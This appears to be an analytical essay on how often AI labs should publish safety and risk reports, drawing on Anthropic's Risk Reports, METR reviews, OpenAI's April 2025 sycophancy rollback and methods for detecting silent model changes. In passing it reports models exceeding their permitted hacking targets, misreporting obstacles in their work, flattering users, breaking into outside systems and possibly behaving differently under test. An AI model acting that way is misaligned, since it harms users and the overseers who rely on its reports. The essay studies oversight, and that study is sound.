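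A margin also works better for what a model can do than for what it tends to do. Labs expect hacking ability to grow, so they can strengthen their safeguards in advance. Honesty is harder to predict, because one round of training can improve it and the next can make it worse. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model exceeded the limits of its tasks. The two findings may come from different tests, but Astra's perfect score was not a reliable guide to its successor's behavior.

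GPT-6.2 Astra also had mixed results. Mowshowitz reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also became easier to jailbreak during development, and OpenAI had to adjust which dangerous requests the model refused. Labs should therefore retest honesty and jailbreak resistance whenever they retrain a model.

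### Objections to reporting later

A report that appears a month after release can't stop a bad launch. Millions of people may have used the model by then, and if the lab has released the weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back. Greenblatt's proposal is safest if the lab must still run its most important tests before release and only the full report can come later.

The lab could publish the main scores and a list of unfinished tests on launch day, then the details within a month. Much of the writing would no longer be rushed, but the testing still would be, and managers would still be reluctant to move a launch date. Outside testers with unfinished work could at least continue after the launch, and the lab would have to publish what they found. Anthropic could have asked Apollo for a follow-up on Opus 4.6 on those terms.

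One person who replied to Greenblatt raised another concern that supports his view, which is that demanding tests before release could discourage labs from releasing their best models at all. A lab could then secretly use those models to speed up its own research, and the public would know less about them than if the lab had released them with a rushed system card. Quarterly reports that covered internal models would remove this way of avoiding disclosure.

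Another reply is that how a lab decides when to test matters more than the dates of its reports. An outside auditor would judge whether the lab's policies on when to test models and what to publish suit the risks, then check whether staff followed them. Such an audit could reveal problems that a system card leaves out, such as a habit of giving testers a model three days before launch. It could also cover models the lab never releases.

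Anthropic has passed an audit of its management system under an international standard. According to the same reply, this is a weaker version of the idea because that kind of audit doesn't cover the most important questions. Even a better audit would mainly show that a lab tested at sensible times and followed its own rules. Someone deciding whether to trust this month's model with their email would still need to know that model's test results.

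## Reporting by the calendar: Anthropic's changing intervals

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, as other labs do, but since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports every three to six months. These come close to the quarterly reports Greenblatt wants, because they don't depend on a release. Anthropic has set deadlines for its safety work since 2023 and has explained most of its changes to them, so outsiders can see how the deadlines worked. It loosened the first deadline because staff were rushing. The current one may be too loose for readers, because AI is improving so fast that a report can describe much weaker models than those in use by the time someone reads it.

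### The three-month clock for testing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the first version, from September 2023, staff had to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Staff also had to test every three months, even if Anthropic had trained nothing bigger, because people keep finding ways to make existing models more capable.

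Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. To keep that commitment, staff had to test models often enough to notice in time when one was approaching a danger threshold.

According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late. Staff used the extra days to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

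In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six, saying that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. An extra week would have been enough to fix a three-day delay. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month rounds had made teams put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods, which is a better reason for doubling the interval.

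Repeated rounds of testing kept taking time that Anthropic needed to build better tests. This resembles the short-termism that economists found in companies, except that no share price was involved. The evidence is one lab's explanation for relaxing its own rule, so it deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic also published the flaws in its tests along with the explanation.

### When to test and when to publish

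The three-month and six-month intervals set when Anthropic's staff had to test, not when they had to publish. The testing interval matters most for a lab's own decisions, and the publishing interval for everyone else's. If a lab tests every month but publishes every six months, it will notice a dangerous change within about a month, but its customers may not hear of it for another five. If it instead publishes every month and tests every six, it will put out five reports in a row with no new test results.

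Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, set a publishing interval for the first time. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and dropped its separate testing interval. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, so the publishing deadline now limits how long Anthropic can delay testing.

Version 3.0 also changed the deadline's purpose. Anthropic no longer promised to keep the risks from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful labs paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, listed this change among criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Under the old policy, a late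 test could have led Anthropic to break its promise without knowing it. Now the company explains in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and outsiders can judge that explanation only if the report is recent enough.

### What Anthropic has to report

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. It introduced the coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before the report is published. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover every model that was public at the time of publication, even one released the night before. Anthropic wanted its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to stay useful for several months, and it expected this to be easier if staff did not have to add very recent changes at short notice. The drawback is that a report can be up to 30 days out of date when it is published.

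A Risk Report must cover every model that was public on the coverage date. It must also cover any internally deployed model that Anthropic decides poses significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. The risks that count here are dangerous misbehaviour in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically included.

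Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report when it releases a model. It must, however, publish an off-cycle analysis, which covers one model's risks between reports, if it considers the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those models, within 30 days of deciding that the model meets this description. A slow decision therefore delays the analysis, even if staff are already using the model.

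Anthropic would have to compare each new model with the last one whose risks it had analysed, so it could not avoid an off-cycle analysis indefinitely by improving its models in small steps. If it released three models in a row without analysing their risks, each 20 percent more capable than the one before, the third would be about 73 percent more capable than the last model it had analysed.

Each Risk Report must also describe notable changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the last report, including temporary ones. This makes it harder for the company to tighten safeguards only for the coverage date. Anthropic must also say whether its decisions to start using riskier models internally between reports still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. System cards can rarely include this kind of review because staff write them before anyone knows how the release will turn out.

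The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026, 171 days after the first. It described the company as of 15 July. A week before that date, Anthropic had allowed itself 30 days to publish, and it used all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. If reporting were tied to releases, the company would not have had to publish anything about Model 2. The report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic had not released it by 15 July.

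A listed company's financial quarters end on fixed dates, but Anthropic can choose any publication date within a three-month range and then a coverage date up to 30 days earlier. A lab could use this freedom to pick a coverage date just before it released a riskier model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so in July, and an off-cycle analysis would cover part of what the report left out. Fixing the coverage dates a year ahead would remove the temptation with little downside.

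The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blog calls the resulting change to Anthropic's rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons a quiet retroactive downgrade. Eleven months is almost twice the longest interval that the policy allows between reports. A lab can publish every report on time and still misdescribe its safeguards if nobody has checked that they work.

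### How much models improve between reports

METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. After *a* months they are therefore longer by a factor of:

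2^(*a*/3.6)

This comes to about 1.8 after three months and 3.2 after six. Readers of a Risk Report also have to add the time between the coverage date and publication. If that is a month, the numbers are:

| Time between reports | Age of the latest report just before the next | Growth in time horizons by then | Average growth while the report is the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
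| 3 months | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 7 months | 3.8 times | 2.3 times |

If Anthropic takes the full six months that its policy allows, its next Risk Report will appear on 14 February 2027. Anyone reading the August report the day before that will be relying on information that is seven months old. If the trend in task length continues, the best models will by then complete tasks almost four times as long as they could in July 2026.

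The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With a 10 percent change, horizons would grow by a factor of between 3.4 and 4.5 over seven months. The horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That error matters less here because it largely cancels out when comparing horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

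A fourfold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model four times as dangerous. METR measures horizons on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, and models have made less progress on work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some risks also depend more on a lab's security or monitoring than on its models' abilities, and those safeguards can improve or worsen at any speed. The trend in time horizons is most useful for judging how quickly an argument that a model isn't capable enough to do something goes out of date.

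Other publications fill much of the gap between Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and outsiders publish their own tests. On 9 June, about halfway between the two Risk Reports, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not find the limit of the model's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. Even so, the results suggested the model was roughly on trend. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

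So a reader in early August had information about Mythos 5 that was two months old, not five. But system cards and outside tests mostly describe one model at a time. The reader still had to rely mainly on the February report for Anthropic's view of its overall risk, including how well it monitors the models its own staff use. Readers usually learn about the abilities of public models with each release, but they may have to wait for the next Risk Report to learn about safeguards inside the company.

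### What METR found, and when

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour by its models from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

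How long their agreement can last depends on why they agreed. If the risk was low because good safeguards would have stopped a misbehaving model, the conclusion might also hold for somewhat better models, but if it was low because the models were not capable enough to do much damage, the conclusion becomes less certain with each new model. By the time the review came out, 97 days after the coverage date, time horizons on METR's trend had grown by a factor of about 1.8. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

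METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with very different delays. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published together with METR's review. METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 a month after it appeared, and took more than twice as long to review the February Risk Report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). METR's review of the same section in the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer still.

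| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | none |
| Sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |
| February Risk Report, automated research | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 days |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| August Risk Report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

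The pilot had no delay because Anthropic held the report back, but the report described models from the summer, so it was already a few months old. If a lab publishes without waiting for the review, readers get newer information but have to take it on trust for two or three months. Under version 3.4, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. But it only has to arrange a full outside review in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic thinks can dramatically speed up AI research.

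The reviews were useful even when they came late. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version after the review. In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By then 113 days had passed since 15 July and time horizons on METR's trend had doubled, which made the warning much less useful.

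On the same day, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Extensive access to the company let METR study Anthropic as it was in October instead of checking what Anthropic had written about July. This is a faster way to use outside experts, but readers could check little of the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. It had made no redactions to the October review, but METR called that review "relatively lightweight" and had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

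Anthropic may be able to shorten the delays by keeping reviewers inside the company. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The article adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. Reviewers who already know the systems could begin work before the coverage date and publish soon after Anthropic's report.

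Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found records that the company's search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January incident happened before the first Risk Report, but even monthly reports would have left it out until someone checked the missing records.

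### A simple rule for choosing the interval

More frequent reports cost more work, and less frequent ones leave readers with older information. Suppose each report costs *c*, and that relying on a report costs readers more as it ages, at a rate of *k* times its age. Over an interval of length *T*, this staleness adds up to *kT*²/2. The total cost per month is then:

*c*/*T* + *kT*/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

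*T* = √(2*c*/*k*)

If a report costs 90 units, the lab should report every six months when *k* is 5 and every three months when *k* is 20. Staleness has to become four times as costly to halve the best interval, because halving the interval also doubles what the lab spends on reports. The month between the coverage date and publication doesn't change the best interval, since it makes every report a month older however often the lab reports.

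The rule suggests that the choice between three and six months may make little difference. If the best interval were slightly over four months, either choice would be only about 6 percent worse than the best interval. Reporting once a year would be about 59 percent worse.

It also suggests that labs will choose intervals that are too long. The lab pays for the report, while customers, governments and the public bear most of the harm from out-of-date information. A lab that counts only a quarter of that harm will report half as often as it should. Off-cycle analyses can justify a longer interval. If they remove three-quarters of the harm, the best interval doubles. Six months may therefore be reasonable for a lab whose off-cycle analyses are prompt and complete, but too long for one that seldom publishes them.

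Nobody has measured *c* or *k* for an AI lab. In the formula, the harm from an old report grows linearly with the report's age, but time horizons grow exponentially. If the harm depends on how far models have advanced since the coverage date, a seven-month-old report does about 13 times as much harm per month as a one-month-old report, rather than seven times as much, and the best interval is shorter. The formula also leaves out sudden jumps in ability, and the interval it gives could be longer than the margin Greenblatt wants labs to keep in their safeguards.

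The work that goes into a report isn't fixed either. A report covering three months has less to describe than one covering six, so it might take less. But Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that when intervals are short, staff are always preparing the next round and have no time to improve the tests. AI may make reports easier to write, which would justify more of them. AI will help less with the tests themselves as long as METR's staff find AI-designed evaluations useless. The formula also leaves out gaming and the loss of comparability when methods change between reports.

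### Other labs' intervals

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind first set fixed intervals for testing and later loosened them. In its first safety framework, from May 2024, it aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. By December 2025, when METR compared the industry's safety policies, Google DeepMind was promising instead to reassess a model once it had gained meaningful new capabilities. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

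| Lab and date of policy | What the interval governs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Testing | Fourfold compute growth or 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Testing | More than twofold compute growth |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Testing | Sixfold compute growth or 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Testing | Fourfold compute growth or 6 months |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | Testing | At most 6 months |
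| Naver, as of December 2025 | Testing | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, as of December 2025 | Testing | Meaningful new capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Publishing | 3 to 6 months |

A lab that promises to test when capabilities change meaningfully can avoid retesting a model that has hardly changed. But the lab has to notice the change before it runs the tests that would reveal it. A fixed schedule requires the lab to test even when nobody suspects a change. Compute growth is easier to measure than capability, but it misses improvements from better tools or instructions.

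One lab's slow timetable can also affect another lab's assessment. G42's policy allows it to rely on a rival's test results. If the rival reports every six months, those results may be seven months old. G42 would also need to know whether the rival had since found ways to get better performance from its model.

Anthropic also sets its own reporting dates, so they don't help readers compare labs. In early 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives one assessment window for all four, from 16 February to 16 March. This put the labs on the same dates without requiring them to agree on a calendar, though it was a pilot and depended on their cooperation.

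### Risk Reports from a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its next Risk Report will be its first as a listed company. Investors who dislike the report will be able to sell their shares, which gives managers who care about the share price a reason to favour safety work that improves the next report. In the models of company accounts, this is one of the conditions for short-termism. The incentive may be weak if investors largely ignore risk ratings.

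The three-month range for publication matters more now. Anthropic must publish its accounts on a legal timetable, but it could delay an unflattering Risk Report until after a share sale, or publish a flattering one early, without breaking its policy. Choosing the dates in advance would prevent this too.

The listing also makes it harder to find independent reviewers. Anthropic's policy bars organisations, individual reviewers and their superiors from reviewing its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company. Until November, few people outside the company and its private investors could own its shares. Now a reviewer might hold some through a pension or index fund without having chosen to, and Anthropic will have to decide whether that counts as a financial interest.

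## An update between reports: ChatGPT in April 2025

Some safety problems end before anyone can report on them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within five days, so a quarterly report would have come too late. A report on release day would probably have been reassuring, because the update had done well in OpenAI's tests, none of which measured flattery.

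### Five days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. In Friday's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories and technical problems, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The entry contained no test results.

OpenAI monitored users' feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy, could be a safety problem as well as an annoyance, partly because so many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Late on Sunday the company edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the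 previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The problem came from training, in which OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals to decide which ones to reinforce. These signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

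A small change in the weights given to training signals can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer if only the main signal counts, but if users' ratings make up 30 percent of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users often rate an answer seconds after reading it, when praise feels good and they haven't yet seen the results of bad advice. Relying on this feedback led the model to favor pleasing users immediately over helping them in the long term.

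### What OpenAI's tests missed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but here the users themselves were at risk. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial had much the same weakness as the new training signal, because both measured what users liked.

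Experienced staff also try out each new model by hand. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the scores and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

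Users could not have learned much about how the model had changed from its name, which remained GPT-4o through several updates. OpenAI counted five major updates after the model's launch in May 2024, and its release notes list five between August 2024 and March 2025, before the April update. In the August entry, OpenAI said it would like to tell users exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that measuring and explaining such changes was still a research problem.

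### What each reporting rule would have caught

Quarterly reports on ChatGPT as it stood on 31 March and 30 June would have missed the April update. Monthly reports would have missed it too, because OpenAI had restored the old version by 30 April. If each quarterly report also had to list every change since the last one, and OpenAI took a month to write it, readers would have learned of the update at the end of July. An outside evaluator who tested the version from one randomly chosen day in the quarter would have had about a one-in-eighteen chance of getting the update.

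A rule requiring a report with each release would have applied only if this update counted as a release. OpenAI published system cards for big new launches, and it considered this a fairly subtle update. Even a compulsory card would have contained mostly good results. A plain description of the training change might have been more useful than the scores, because outsiders who read that OpenAI was now training on users' ratings could have asked whether it had tested for flattery.

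Event-triggered reporting would have worked only with the right trigger. Requiring a report after any retraining would have produced the same reassuring scores. Requiring one after a drop in safety scores would have had no effect, because no score measured the problem. But OpenAI might have caught the problem if a rule had required a second look before launch whenever testers had doubts. A rule triggered by withdrawing a model would have required a report on 28 April, but OpenAI published both its accounts that week without such a rule.

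In June 2025, OpenAI updated another model, o4-mini, to change the length of its answers. This time it was measuring the right thing. Less than a week later, its automated monitoring found that more of the model's content was being flagged, so it withdrew the update. OpenAI explained the reason in one sentence in its release notes, with no figures, so outsiders could not tell how serious the problem had been.

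### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

After the April update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to list known limitations. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

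After the October 2025 update on mental distress, OpenAI added its new tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its standard checks before release, according to *GPT-5.1*, a system card from November 2025. It has also published less favorable results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, from May 2026, reports that the new model did slightly worse than the previous one on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant.

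Some independent evidence suggests that the models improved. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, and people graded each reply. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior per reply as GPT-5, counting flattery, harmful advice and encouragement of delusions. But GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply. There were only 14 conversations for each model, and the graders agreed only moderately with one another.

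OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. On 22 January 2026 it announced that it had changed a model's standing instructions to make its tone more conversational, which it might not have announced in the past. But its notes on style updates in February, March and May described improvements without mentioning weaknesses in the models' behaviour. Earlier, on 10 January, it had cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before answering, intentionally in two settings and accidentally in a third. The change appears in its release notes only under 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

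Reducing a model's thinking time can affect its safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested it on unrelated behavior, such as whether it sought more power than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This suggests that labs should retest a model when they change how long it thinks, even if its weights stay the same. It doesn't show that OpenAI's change made GPT-5.2 less safe, because Kaplan used much smaller models and caused the problem deliberately.

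On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make answers shorter and reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. This time OpenAI published a safety document with the change, an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Luna. But readers had to know which model they were using because, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT meant Luna on the free and cheapest plans and Sol for most paying users. On the Plus and Pro plans, the update applied only to the model that took over when a user reached a message limit.

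### Anthropic's serving faults

A model's behaviour can also change when nobody has retrained it or meant to change anything. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got far more bad answers than the average user.

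Anthropic introduced the other two faults in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide this last fault until they removed it.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults may also have affected too few requests. Suppose a model normally gets 90 percent of a 400-question test right, but only 80 percent when requests go to the wrong server. If 16 percent of requests are affected, the score falls by 1.6 points, about as much as it would typically vary by chance. If 0.8 percent are affected, it falls by less than a tenth of a point.

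Users noticed the faults before tests detected them. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. But engineers had trouble using those reports, partly because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read, and partly because each fault caused different symptoms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

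The usual reporting rules wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic hadn't released or retrained anything, and a quarterly report covering 31 August, when the first fault was at its worst, could still have missed it because the tests weren't sensitive enough. Anthropic promised better tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users, which is more useful than an extra report.

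In March 2026, users were again the first to notice a decline. Anthropic traced it to three changes to Claude Code, including a lower default for how hard the model thinks and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

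### How outsiders detect silent changes

Researchers outside a lab can look for changes in a model by sending it the same prompts on different dates and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

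Some of the difference between two sets of answers is due to chance, because models don't always answer the same way twice. Kaplan points out that in this study an unchanged version's answers differed between runs 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7 percent in another. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's fall of 33 points, but it could explain a change of two or three.

Kirgis and colleagues found an even larger change under a single name. OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models, has a name that always leads to the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-5. An earlier project tested it in mid-August 2025 and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it with the same 14 opening prompts in early October, good behaviour greatly outweighed bad. OpenAI's 3 October update on mental distress may explain the reversal, but the API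 name didn't show which version had answered.

Testing through an API can also misrepresent what ordinary users get. In the same study, GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API, even though OpenAI offered the API version for studying the model's chat behavior.

Newer methods look for any change in a model, not just a change in one ability. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares large samples of a model's writing from two dates to estimate whether they came from the same model. The test can also detect when a service starts mixing in answers from another model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. This method can detect a single step of extra training, and its prompts can be as short as one word or part of a word. But on OpenRouter, a service that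 connects developers to hundreds of models, only 23 percent of the connections the researchers could reach returned these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this problem by using prompts for which the model is almost undecided between two next words. The probability that it picks the first word is:

1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*t*))

Here *d* is the first word's lead over the second in the model's internal scoring, and *t* is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Suppose *t* is 0.1 and the words are tied, so the model picks each half the time. If an update gives the first word a lead of only 0.2, the model will pick it 88 percent of the time, and a tester will soon notice. If the first word had started with a lead of 2, the model would almost always have picked it both before and after the update. Among methods that need only the model's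 answers, this one costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best.

The same paper gives a reason to keep monitoring chatbots even when a lab announces no new model. In three incidents in 2025, bad updates or rogue employees changed the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

A change detector does not measure whether a change is dangerous. It would probably have detected all five earlier updates to GPT-4o as well as the one in April, but its results would not have distinguished April's from the others. It is more useful as a cheap way to decide when to run safety tests. An outside group could check a model every day and test for sycophancy, jailbreaks and other problems only when the model had changed. Readers would get more current information without the lab having to write more reports, but only about models that outsiders can use.

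### Models that learn while people use them

All these methods depend on a model staying the same for a while between changes. Some future models may keep learning from their users, so that their weights change all the time. Researchers call this continual learning. It differs from the memory features in today's chatbots, which look up facts about a user without changing the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a hypothetical coding assistant to show how safety evaluations would become outdated. The assistant refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth and are happier when the assistant helps them. If it learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually refuse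 less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its rules. GPT-4o learned to flatter people in a similar way, but OpenAI could withdraw that update because it had a previous version to restore.

The assistant might also learn about hacking from security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and be more careful during them. Tying reports to releases would give no clear date for a new report. According to the article, there is no natural point, such as a million or ten million conversations, at which the assistant becomes a new version.

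In January 2026 the article's author thought continual learning was still some way off for the most advanced models. Cursor is already closer to continual learning than most companies because it retrains its coding model often. But the model still comes in separate versions, so an evaluator can at least say which version a result applies to.

Testing more often is only a partial solution, because a model that learns from its users could also learn from its evaluators and get better at passing tests without becoming safer. A lab could avoid this by saving a copy on the coverage date and testing it with learning switched off. The results would be accurate for that copy, and the lab could say how long it expected them to hold. The article also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals are still intact, though researchers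 don't yet have reliable ways to check those mechanisms.

It also proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Suppose the lab has to retest once the model's refusal rate for harmful requests has fallen by two percentage points. If the rate falls by 0.1 points a day, the lab has to retest after 20 days, and if it falls by 0.5 points a day, after four. The faster the model changes, the sooner the lab has to retest it. But the lab has to choose in advance what to measure, and a limit on refusals would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery.

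## Reporting when something changes: the European code and California's law

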